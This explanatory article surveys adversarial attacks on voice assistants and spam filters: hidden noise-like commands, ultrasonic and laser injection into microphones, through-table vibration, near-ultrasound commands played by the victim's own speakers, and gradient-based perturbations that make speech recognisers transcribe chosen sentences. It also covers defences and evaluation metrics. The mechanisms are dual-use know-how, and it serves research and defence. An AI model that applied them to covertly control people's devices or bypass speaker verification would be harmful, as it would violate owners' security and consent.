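# Fooling voice assistants and spam filters with machine-generated inputs

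## What are the two targets, and what does it mean to fool them?

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests on a phone or speaker, in a car, or over a call line. A spam filter uses evidence about an email's sender, links and text to decide whether it reaches the inbox. Both act automatically on input from strangers, since anyone within earshot can speak to a voice assistant and anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it.

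Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people exploit models that learn from data, including those in voice assistants and spam filters. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give the output they want. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Speech recognisers, which turn sound into text, became targets later.

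### From a sound to an action

A spoken request passes through several programs in turn. The microphone converts sound into a voltage, and a converter samples the voltage to produce a stream of numbers. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the conventional design, in which software then cuts the stream into short overlapping frames and reduces each frame to a list of features that summarise how much energy the sound has at each frequency.

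Most of what a microphone picks up is not meant for the device, so the assistant stays dormant until it detects a wake word. Apple has published a fairly detailed account of this step for "Hey Siri" and "Siri" as of iOS 17. A small neural network on a low-power processor, which must miss very few real triggers, scores the incoming sound against the phonemes of the trigger phrases and discards audio that does not contain them. If the score is high enough, a larger model on the main processor, which must be more accurate, examines the same audio again. Further models then check the whole utterance for false alarms, because "seriously" and "cereal" can be mistaken for the wake word.

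Personal devices also use speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, though not every assistant has this check. The owner says five sample phrases during set-up, and the phone stores a statistical representation of the voice. Later it compares each new utterance with that representation and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Apple runs this comparison twice, once on the trigger phrase alone and once on the full request, because a longer sample gives a more reliable result.

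The speech recogniser comes next. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides it into an acoustic model, which maps sound to phonemes, and a language model, which predicts the words. An interpretation step then extracts the key information from the sentence and starts the operation, such as unlocking a door or sending a message. In early versions of Siri, only the wake-word detector ran on the phone. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes the main speech recognition and the interpretation as running on the company's servers.

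An attacker usually needs several of these programs to make mistakes, or at least to respond as the attack requires. Even if the recogniser would transcribe a recording exactly as the attacker wants, the recording achieves nothing if the phone has not woken or if speaker verification rejects the voice. This is one reason an attack on a speech recogniser alone is weaker evidence than an attack on a working phone.

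Newer assistants merge much of this chain into one audio-language model, which takes sound directly as input and answers or acts on it. An encoder called an audio tokenizer converts the waveform into a sequence of representations, which the language model processes much as it processes words. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) describes such an encoder, the front end of Apple's system-wide dictation. Apple (2026) has also rebuilt Siri on a new family of models that run partly on the device and partly on servers. According to Apple, the most powerful on-device model has 20 billion parameters and handles both dictation and expressive speech output. Developers can buy similar technology for their own products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which reasons about spoken requests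 and supports applications that act on them in real time. It can call several external software functions in parallel (*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*).

The merger matters for security because an audio-language model can act without first producing a written transcript. In the older chain, the recogniser passes a transcript to the interpreter, and a programmer can add a rule between them that blocks certain sentences. In an audio-language model, background speech, tone of voice and noise can all reach the component that chooses the action.

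### From a message to the inbox

An email meets its first checks before any software analyses the text. These checks concern the sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, and there are three of them:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send mail for it.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) attaches a cryptographic signature that ties the message to a domain.
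- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) passes a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

The match can be strict, meaning the domains are identical, or relaxed, meaning both belong to the same organisation. The owner can also ask receivers to treat failing messages in a certain way, but receivers need not comply.

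*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, states that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. It does not show whether the message is safe. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can publish correct records for it and pass all three checks. The standard does not cover the content of the message or the sender's display name, which is often all that a phone shows.

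Mail providers therefore treat authentication as one input among several. Reputation systems score the sending domain, the sending server and any linked sites on their past behaviour. Hand-written rules catch known patterns, such as a dangerous attachment type. A text classifier, a model trained on past mail, estimates from the wording how likely the message is to be spam. Finally, users report spam or move messages out of the junk folder, and the provider uses this feedback to update the reputation scores and the training data. Providers order and weight these stages differently, and keep most of the details secret.

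Experiments often isolate the text classifier, which is the easiest part to rebuild in a laboratory. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep learning models on real-world datasets by changing characters, words and sentences and by using AI-generated paragraphs. Word and sentence changes markedly raised the number of spam messages the models let through. This result is about text classifiers rather than complete spam filters. The same message sent from a server with a bad reputation might never have reached the classifier, and a clumsily worded message from a trusted account might have got through anyway.

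### Where perception and computation part

Besides being open to strangers, voice assistants and spam filters are vulnerable because attackers can exploit differences between what the machine computes and what a person perceives. A microphone can respond to frequencies above the range of human hearing. A text classifier processes character codes, so a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" are different inputs even though they look the same.

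An attack on a voice assistant has to fool only the machine, as long as people nearby don't notice it. Spam has to get past the filter and then persuade a human reader. This limits how far a spammer can disguise the text, because the reader still has to understand the offer.

The general form of an adversarial example makes the gap precise. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input and t the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the perturbation d, the change to the input, that solves

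minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) = t.

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change. For a recording, it might be the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples, or the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single sample. Many attacks on speech solve an easier problem. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, any altered recording will do if its distance from the original stays below a chosen limit ε. An attacker with full access to a speech recogniser can find d by following the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the sound change the output most.

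The formula suits sound better than text. Adding a small number to every sample of a recording produces another recording, but a letter can't be changed by a small amount. For an email, d has to stand for a set of edits, such as swapped characters, replaced words or an extra paragraph, and its size has to stand for the number of edits or the shift in meaning. NIST similarly notes that text models in general have discrete inputs, and that a useful adversarial example has to preserve the meaning of the original.

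The target output t also differs. A simple spam filter has two possible outputs, so any error on a spam message is the one the spammer wants. A speech recogniser can output any sentence, so making it produce some wrong sentence (an untargeted attack) is much easier than making it produce a particular one (a targeted attack). Only a targeted attack gives the attacker control of the device.

Researchers use the size of a change to an input as a proxy for whether people would notice it, but real attackers may not care about keeping changes small. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, which impersonate a company to collect passwords or money. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

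### What the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows

Evasion means misleading a trained model with a crafted input, without changing the model. Most attacks on voice assistants and spam filters are evasion attacks. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Spam filters are exposed to poisoning because they retrain on mail that strangers send. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email to a filter's training data. The filter then flagged more legitimate email as spam. Attackers rarely have access to a commercial voice assistant's training data, but they may be able to attack during enrolment, when a speaker verification system learns its user's voice from speech samples. Wang and colleagues describe one such attack, FenceSitter, which hides a trigger in those samples.

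In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be confidence scores or just final labels. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. White-box results show how badly a model can fail in the worst case, but they do not show that an outsider could cause that failure. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it, also tests the worst case, and NIST regards it as the proper way to evaluate any defence.

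Black-box attackers have two main ways to make up for what they do not know. One is to query the target many times and infer which changes help. According to NIST, recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but Wang and colleagues consider 1,000 the minimum for accurate gradient estimates against voice systems, whose operators also limit how often one user may query them. The other is to train or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the real target. This works if the attack transfers, meaning that it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. NIST reports that researchers attacked the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint this way, by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

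An attack that fools one model does not reliably fool another. Wang and colleagues tested six attack techniques on commercial voice systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found white-box attacks ineffective when the attacker had only black-box access. The tests date from 2023, before assistants moved to audio-language models.

Audio attacks also differ in how the sound reaches the model. An over-the-air attack plays the sound through a loudspeaker into the device's microphone, while a digital attack feeds the model a file. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) makes the same distinction between physical and digital attacks on robots and vehicles. A delicate perturbation that works perfectly as a file can fail across a room, because the sound loses energy with distance and walls and furniture add echoes.

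### What counts as AI-generated

The phrase "AI-generated input" covers three different things in this field, and they threaten different components.

To find a perturbation by optimisation, an attacker searches against a model, so they need access to the target or to a substitute that resembles it. The perturbation may sound like faint noise and mean nothing to a person.

A synthetic voice imitates a particular person. Text-to-speech systems read text aloud in the victim's voice, while voice conversion makes someone else's speech sound like the victim's. Both need samples of the victim's speech, but neither requires knowledge of the speaker verification system that the attacker wants to pass. The resulting audio doesn't have to be a small change to an existing recording.

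Language models produce ordinary prose. A spammer can use one to write a new message for every recipient or to reword a message that a filter has learned to catch. Neither requires access to the filter, although a patient spammer could also test drafts against a filter and keep those that pass.

Several important attacks involve no AI on the attacker's side. Attackers can shift speech above the range of human hearing to exploit the microphone's electronics. Replaying a recording of the owner requires only a loudspeaker. Spammers misspelled words, inserted invisible characters and padded messages with innocent words long before language models could generate text. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a language model reads or hears, and the model follows them. Even these instructions can be a plain sentence that a person typed.

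### How the experiments keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Rates from different experiments are often not comparable, because an attempt can be an audio file fed to a model or a command played in a room, and success can mean a matching transcript or a completed action. Rates for spam also depend on whether the researchers counted only messages that the filter caught before the attack.

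The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a system wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day loses about one every two days, and it could be something important, such as a job offer. Designers therefore set filters to let doubtful messages through, which allows some spam to get past. The same measure applies to detectors of altered audio. A detector that catches every attack but rejects one in ten ordinary commands would be impractical for home use.

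Word error rate measures how far a transcript departs from the correct one. Count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn on the kitchen light", the word error rate is 1/5, or 20 percent, though the meaning has reversed. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the recogniser inserts enough words. An untargeted attack aims to raise the rate. For a targeted attack, researchers may instead compare the transcript with the attacker's sentence, in which case a low rate means success. The starting rate also matters when interpreting a change, since a rise from 2 to 4 percent doubles the errors, while a rise from 30 to 32 percent increases them by only about 7 percent. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio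 Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* reports relative differences for this reason.

Equal error rate is a measure used in speaker verification. A speaker verification system can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the owner. AppleInsider's *Apple explains 'Hey Siri' speaker recognition in latest Machine Learning Journal update* reports that Apple calls these errors "imposter accept" and "false reject". A stricter threshold reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful rejections. The equal error rate is the rate at the threshold where the two are equal, so a system with an equal error rate of 2 percent can be set to accept 2 percent of impostors and reject the owner 2 percent of the time. The result depends on which impostors were tested, so a low rate against other people's natural voices is weak evidence that the system would reject cloned ones.

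Signal-to-noise ratio measures how loud the original recording is relative to the perturbation. It is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their powers, in decibels. The original has 100 times the power of the perturbation at 20 decibels and 10,000 times at 40 decibels, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. The ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice, because one sound can mask another at a nearby frequency. Some attackers hide perturbations this way, so two perturbations with the same ratio can differ a good deal in how audible they are.

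## How can a device obey a command that nobody hears?

An attacker can exploit either of the two stages that process sound before a voice assistant's trained model does. The microphone can output speech even when nobody in the room has heard any, and the next stage reduces the microphone's output to a list of features. Attacks on these stages need little or no knowledge of the model, unlike perturbations computed against a particular speech recogniser.

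### Speech degraded until it sounds like noise

A recogniser keeps less of a sound than a listener does. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, took a recorded command, computed its features, and built a new sound from those features alone, with some noise added. The new sound has roughly the features the recogniser needs but lacks much of the detail people use to make out words. The researchers played it to the recogniser and listened to it themselves to judge whether they could understand it. They restored detail if the recogniser failed and removed more if a person could follow the words. This black-box attack requires only the recogniser's transcripts.

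Researchers played three commands, with recorded background noise, from a loudspeaker about three metres from two phones that used Google's speech recogniser. Paid listeners transcribed the commands online.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, degraded | Listeners, normal | Listeners, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
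| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

On average, the phones interpreted 60 percent of the degraded commands correctly, and the listeners understood 41 percent. The attack clearly succeeded with the wake phrase, which the phones recognized as well as the normal version but most people could not understand. It clearly failed with "Call 911", because more listeners understood the degraded version, which the researchers had thought unintelligible, than the normal one. The researchers suggest that the phrase may be very familiar to Americans, and that it would have been better to test candidates on outsiders first. The listeners could also replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who heard the sound once in a room would probably understand less.

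The same team did much better when they had full knowledge of the recogniser, the open-source CMU Sphinx. They searched for a sound that would take Sphinx through the right phonemes as quickly as possible, using about four frames per phoneme instead of the dozen or so in ordinary speech. Shortening phonemes hinders people more than Sphinx, which is fairly insensitive to phoneme length. Sphinx transcribed one such command correctly in 82 of 100 playings, while listeners got the meaning in only 1 of 377 transcriptions. When the sound came between two spoken sentences, only 24 percent of listeners tried to transcribe it. The conditions were favourable, though, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, and the search took 32 hours for a single command.

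Anyone nearby hears these hidden commands as a burst of noise. The phones in the black-box test stopped recognising speech beyond 3.5 metres. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, tried to design attacks that did not depend on one model and one set of audio hardware, and Wang and colleagues list 12 target models for their method. The Sphinx figures are harder to apply to newer systems, because Sphinx is a statistical type of recogniser that neural networks have largely replaced.

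Carlini and colleagues also tested two defences. The first deleted a random 8 percent of the audio samples before recognition. Google's recogniser then transcribed about 27 percent of the degraded commands correctly, down from about 42 percent, and its accuracy on normal speech fell by only about 1 percent. Deleting 20 percent of the samples lowered the share of degraded commands transcribed correctly to 7 percent, but it reduced accuracy on normal speech by about 14 percent, which is too much for a product. The second defence was a classifier trained to separate normal from degraded speech. It caught 99.8 percent of the black-box commands with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, but only 69 percent of the Sphinx commands, a kind it had not seen in training. The researchers accept that an attacker might design commands to get past both defences.

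### Ultrasound that becomes speech inside the microphone

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) sent voice commands as ultrasound, which lies above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The attack works because the microphone and its amplifier distort the signal before it reaches the device's low-pass filter. The filter then removes everything above the audible range, and the signal becomes digital.

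An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound pressure. A real one is better described by

output = A·s + B·s²,

where s is the incoming sound, A is the normal gain and B is a small coefficient for the unwanted squared term. The attacker takes the spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, of frequency f:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft).

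All the energy in s lies near f, so a person hears nothing. Because cos²θ = ½ + ½cos(2θ), squaring gives

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πft).

The second part lies near 2f, and the unsquared term A·s lies near f. The low-pass filter removes both. The first part has no carrier in it at all, and expands to ½ + m + ½m². The ½ is a constant voltage, which the circuit blocks. What reaches the speech recogniser is therefore

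B·(m(t) + ½m(t)²).

This is the spoken command plus distortion. If m stays between −1 and 1, the distortion is at most half as large as the command.

In a bench test, Zhang and colleagues put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier, so that the transmitted sound contained 18, 20 and 22 kHz. Squaring this signal creates new tones at the differences between those frequencies, the strongest at 2 kHz. Both types of microphone they tested produced a 2 kHz signal, although the transmitted sound contained none. The filter cannot remove the command at this point because the command now occupies the same frequencies as real speech.

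The researchers then attacked 16 kinds of device, including phones, a watch, a laptop, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car, which ran seven speech recognition systems between them. They counted an attack as successful only if the device got every word right. The attack worked on nearly all the devices, but at distances that ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. The Echo responded at 165 centimetres and an iPhone 6s at no more than 12. These differences came mostly from the audio hardware, and the researchers had to tune the carrier to each model. An Apple Watch accepted the airplane-mode command every time against office noise, 80 percent of the time against café noise and 30 percent of the time against street noise.

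In parallel work, Song and Mittal reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that they had controlled an Android phone at 3 metres in every attempt, and an Echo at 2 metres in 80 percent of attempts. Going much further is difficult because a loudspeaker also has a squared term, so at high power it turns the ultrasound back into speech that people in the room can hear. Other researchers avoided this by splitting the signal across 61 speakers, none of which emitted enough of it to be audible alone. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), this raised the range to 7.6 metres. Walls and windows weaken ultrasound, which reduces the range.

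### Through tables and windows

SurfingAttack (2020) sends the ultrasound through a solid surface instead of air. The attacker hides a vibrating disc under a table, and the vibrations travel through the tabletop into a phone lying on it, where the microphone's nonlinearity recovers the command as before. The attack doesn't need a line of sight. A second device under the table can record the assistant's answers, so the attacker can carry on a conversation. Qiben Yan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* that the team could extract passcodes from private messages by having the assistant read them aloud.

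Reports of the results disagree. Scientific American reported that the attack worked on 17 phone models, while other accounts give 15 out of 17. Schneier (2020), in *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves*, gives a distance of 43 centimetres through glass or wood, while The Hacker News (2020) gives 30 feet, or about 9 metres. The table's material and the disc's power could explain much of this gap, but the shorter figure is safer to assume for ordinary furniture. The phone has to lie directly on the surface. SciTechDaily reported that the team proposed a tablecloth as one defence, because soft woven fabric transmits the vibrations poorly.

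Light reaches much further than either. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser beam. If the beam's brightness follows the waveform of a recorded command, so does the microphone's output. The response is roughly proportional to the change in brightness, so this attack does not depend on squaring.

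To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the light at its parts one at a time. The strongest signal came from the chip that turns the diaphragm's movement into a voltage, probably because light creates a current in the chip's transistors. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy removed that signal. Light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, and the researchers suspect that the light makes the diaphragm vibrate.

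All 17 devices the researchers tested accepted commands sent by laser. For the range tests, they required four different commands to succeed three times in a row. A Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus met this standard at 110 metres, the length of the corridor, with a beam no more powerful than a legal laser pointer's. Phones needed a stronger beam and responded at 5 to 10 metres. In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower and controlled a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

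The beam has to hit the microphone's opening, so a speaker out of view of any window is safe from this attack. Someone may also notice the spot of light. An infrared laser, whose spot is invisible, worked at 30 centimetres, but the researchers did not test it at long range because of the danger to eyes.

### Commands from ordinary loudspeakers

An attacker could embed the noise-like commands in an online video, though anyone nearby would hear them. The ultrasound and laser attacks are silent, but in the experiments above someone had to bring equipment near the target or aim it at the target. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu showed that the victim's own loudspeaker can deliver a command that most people cannot hear. The attacker puts the signal into an app, a web page or a video, and the attack happens wherever the signal plays.

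The difficulty is a lack of room in the spectrum. Ordinary loudspeakers can produce sound up to about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz, which leaves a band 6 kHz wide. The signal in DolphinAttack carries two mirror-image copies of the speech, one on each side of the carrier. Since Siri needs speech up to about 6 kHz, the pair would take up 12 kHz and spill into the audible range. Xia and colleagues transmitted only one copy. Squaring then leaves

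m + ½(m² + m̂²),

where m̂ is the command with each of its frequencies shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The distortion is different, but the command survives.

In one version of the attack, a device's loudspeaker controls the assistant on the same device, which worked on 10 of 17 devices. An assistant mutes or lowers its own loudspeaker soon after it detects the wake word, so the rest of the command has to play before then. Xia and colleagues measured the shortest delay as 0.77 seconds. "Open the door" fit within that time when a synthetic voice spoke quickly, but a Spanish text message asking for money did not. In the other version, the loudspeaker controls the assistant on another device nearby, so the time limit doesn't apply. This worked on 16 of the 17 devices.

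Distance is the main obstacle to the second version. An iPhone's loudspeaker usually had to be within 10 centimetres of the target. A television's range was between about 30 centimetres and 4.6 metres, depending on the target, and a car stereo's was similar. For attacks within one device, the volume had to be at least 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. Audio compression can also destroy the signal. MP3 compression discards most sound above 16 kHz, and the attack on Siri failed in that format, though it still worked on assistants that need a narrower band of speech. Some young people can hear sounds this high, so the attack is not silent for everyone.

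### From a recorded command to an action

Once the microphone picks up a command, the device still has to wake, accept the voice and carry out the request without alerting its owner.

Smart speakers woke to any voice in these experiments, but phones checked who was speaking. Zhang and colleagues enrolled one synthetic voice with Siri and tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. In 2020 Sugawara and colleagues enrolled a woman's voice on four phones and tablets. Among 18 ready-made synthetic voices, they found one that passed on each device. They also found that Apple and Google checked the voice only on the wake word, so a man's voice could give the rest of the command. Apple's later account of Siri describes a second voice comparison on the full request, which suggests that this gap has narrowed on its devices. A convincing clone of the owner's voice would get past both checks.

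Siri and the Alexa app refused some requests, such as opening a front door, until the user unlocked the phone. Smart speakers have no screen to unlock, so they rely on spoken PINs. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts. Google left the check to the makers of connected products, and one popular smart lock allowed unlimited guesses at 13 seconds each. At that rate, a program would need at most 36 hours to try every four-digit code, and in the test it opened the door. Garage doors often had no PIN. The researchers could unlock a Tesla by voice but not start it. They could start a Ford, but the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted it out of park.

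The assistant's spoken reply can give an attack away, but attackers have found this weakness the easiest to manage. Their first command can be to turn the volume down, although some devices are still faintly audible at their lowest volume, and the indicator lights still come on. This fails when the attack plays through the device's own loudspeaker, because lowering the volume usually weakens the attack signal too. Xia and colleagues could attack 10 devices this way, but only the three iPhones stayed silent, because they control the volume of Siri's replies separately from that of media.

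### Changing the microphone, or looking for traces

The most direct defence against ultrasound is a microphone that does not respond to it. The existing filter comes after the microphone and its amplifier, which is too late, so the change has to be made in one of those two parts. Zhang and colleagues recommended this, and cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which already resisted their attack well.

Xia and colleagues later found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted inaudible commands because its amplifier has low gain, meaning that it boosts the signal only a little. The amplifier's output stayed proportional to the input up to 115 decibels, whereas on an iPhone X the squared term became noticeable at 73. But low gain also makes a phone worse at picking up quiet speech. When the researchers played a soft voice from 50 centimetres away, Siri on the iPhone 6 Plus woke in 10 percent of attempts and never recognised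 the command, while the iPhone X and XR succeeded every time. Later iPhones have higher gain and are vulnerable again. Xia and colleagues suspect that Apple raised the gain to make Siri work better.

A circuit could instead cancel the attack. Zhang and colleagues proposed a module placed before the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present. It would detect a carrier with speech on it, recover the speech, and subtract it from the microphone's output. Ordinary speech would pass through unchanged because it has no matching copy in the ultrasonic range. This avoids the problem with low gain, but it requires new hardware and so wouldn't protect devices already in people's homes.

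Software can look for traces that the squaring leaves in a recording. Zhang and colleagues noticed that recovered commands differ from normal recordings between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It classified all 14 test samples correctly. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because every sample was the phrase "Hey Siri" from one of two speech synthesisers. Xia and colleagues say that their single-copy signal can evade earlier detectors of this kind.

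Xia and colleagues' own detector relies more directly on the physics. It squares the part of the recording above 16 kHz and measures how closely the result matches the part below 16 kHz. The two will match if the microphone produced the speech by squaring a high-frequency signal, but not if a person spoke. The detector made no errors on 300 recordings, 100 of them genuine speech. They argue that an attacker cannot avoid the match without spoiling the attack. However, they ran the test as a simulation on recordings from a single phone model and did not report trying to defeat the detector. The method also requires the high-frequency signal to survive into the digital recording. NUIT's signal mostly does, because it lies at or just above the edge of hearing, but a carrier well above 20 kHz, as in DolphinAttack, would be lost, leaving nothing to compare.

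Extra sensors can also help. Xia and colleagues cite defences that compare several microphones or use a phone's motion sensor, and consider them effective against inaudible attacks on devices that have the parts. Comparing microphones looks especially promising against lasers, because a voice in the room would reach every microphone, whereas Sugawara and colleagues aimed their laser at only one. All the devices they tested had more than one microphone, yet still accepted the command. Opaque resin over the chip would also help, though the epoxy experiment suggests that it would weaken the attack without stopping it. Several microphone makers already used such resin, but it was not common in smart speakers.

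Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple and a major microphone supplier about the laser attack before they published. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether the makers changed their hardware in response. For ultrasound, the best evidence is that 16 of 17 devices, including a 2021 MacBook Pro, still responded to NUIT six years after DolphinAttack. In *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, a news release from the University of Texas at San Antonio, Chen said manufacturers would still need to address the nonlinearity and advised people to use earphones in the meantime. Most of the devices in these tests are now old, so the measured distances may not apply to a phone bought in 2026. Replacing the speech recogniser with an audio-language model would not by itself prevent these attacks, because the microphone adds the command to the recording before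 any model processes it.

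## How is a recording altered so that a speech recogniser writes down a different sentence?

The attacks in this section start from a recording that doesn't contain the attacker's command, such as a song or a harmless sentence. The attacker adds a perturbation computed to make the speech recogniser write down the command, while a person still hears the original song or sentence. An ultrasonic command, by contrast, contains the words that the attacker wants the device to carry out.

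Houdini, an early method from 2017, could only produce transcripts that sounded similar to the original words. Its inventors thought targeted attacks, which force a chosen output, were much harder on speech than on images. Carlini and Wagner then showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) that an attacker who knows the recogniser's internals can make it output almost any sentence.

### From a target sentence to a new waveform

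Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser. DeepSpeech divides each second of a recording into 50 frames. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, for a space, and for a "blank" symbol that adds nothing to the text.

Frames do not line up with letters, because a speaker may hold one vowel for many frames. DeepSpeech's developers trained it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which accounts for every possible timing. CTC turns a sequence of frame symbols into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it.

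Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each one the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. The sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all reduce to the text "a". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.72. The CTC loss is the negative natural logarithm of this sum, about 0.33. It would be 0 if the text "a" had a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

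Developers train a recogniser by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on the correct transcript. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the recording to lower the loss on a wrong one:

1. Choose a target sentence t, and start with the original recording x and a perturbation d of zero.
2. Run x + d through the recogniser and compute the CTC loss on t.
3. Work backwards through the network and the feature extraction to find how a small change to each audio sample would affect the loss. This is the gradient.
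4. Change d slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while keeping it under a loudness limit.
5. When the recogniser outputs exactly t, lower the limit and continue until no quieter perturbation can be found.

In each round, the attacker solves

minimise ‖d‖² + c·L(x + d, t) subject to loudness(d) ≤ τ,

where L is the CTC loss, c sets how much the loss matters compared with the size of the perturbation, and τ is the current limit. The attack needs many small steps. On images, one step along the gradient is often enough to fool a classifier, but Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could only garble speech.

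They took 100 recordings and tried to turn each into ten different wrong sentences. Every attempt succeeded, with no misspellings allowed. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording. They compared the largest sample of each, using 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A perturbation 30 decibels quieter therefore has an amplitude of

10^(−30/20) ≈ 0.032

times that of the recording, or about one thirty-second. The results varied a lot, with 95 percent of perturbations between 15 and 45 decibels quieter, which is from about one-sixth of the recording's amplitude to less than one-hundredth. The louder ones would be easy to hear.

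Each extra character in the target sentence made the perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as words took a perturbation only 20 decibels below the music. Making it output no text for speech was easiest, and worked with a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the speech.

Adding random noise to these recordings undid the attack, even when the noise was too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation that survived such noise, but it had to be about 10 decibels louder. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder. None of their recordings worked when played through a speaker and picked up by a microphone.

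The perturbation can also make the speaker harder to recognise. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to alter recordings of up to 109 people, then tested whether two speaker recognition models still matched each recording to the right person. At a threshold that accepted 0.1 percent of impostors, both models matched every recording when the target sentence was "yes" or "open the door". For the longest target sentences, the match rate fell to between 44 and 75 percent. An attacker who alters a recording of a device's owner may therefore get a short command past speaker verification but have trouble with a long one.

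### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A single loudness limit models hearing poorly because it ignores masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. MP3 encoders use masking to save space by discarding detail that listeners would not hear.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same hearing thresholds to decide where to add sound. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that combines a neural network with an older statistical method. For each moment and frequency, they calculated how much sound they could add while staying below the threshold, and scaled the gradient so that most of the change went where they could add more. They also searched for the timing that best fitted the target sentence to the sounds already in the recording.

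Hiding the perturbation made the attack harder. Without the thresholds, Kaldi's transcripts had a word error rate of 1.4 percent, measured against the target sentence. With them, the rate was 64 percent, and choosing a better timing reduced it to 36 percent. When the researchers then let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by more and searched for longer, the attack succeeded with 98 of 100 speech recordings.

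In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the altered speech as accurately as the original, and nobody picked up the hidden sentence. So the hidden sentence was unintelligible, but people might still have noticed something wrong with the sound. When another group compared versions side by side, they usually rated the altered ones lower. The perturbation was harder to hear in music than in speech.

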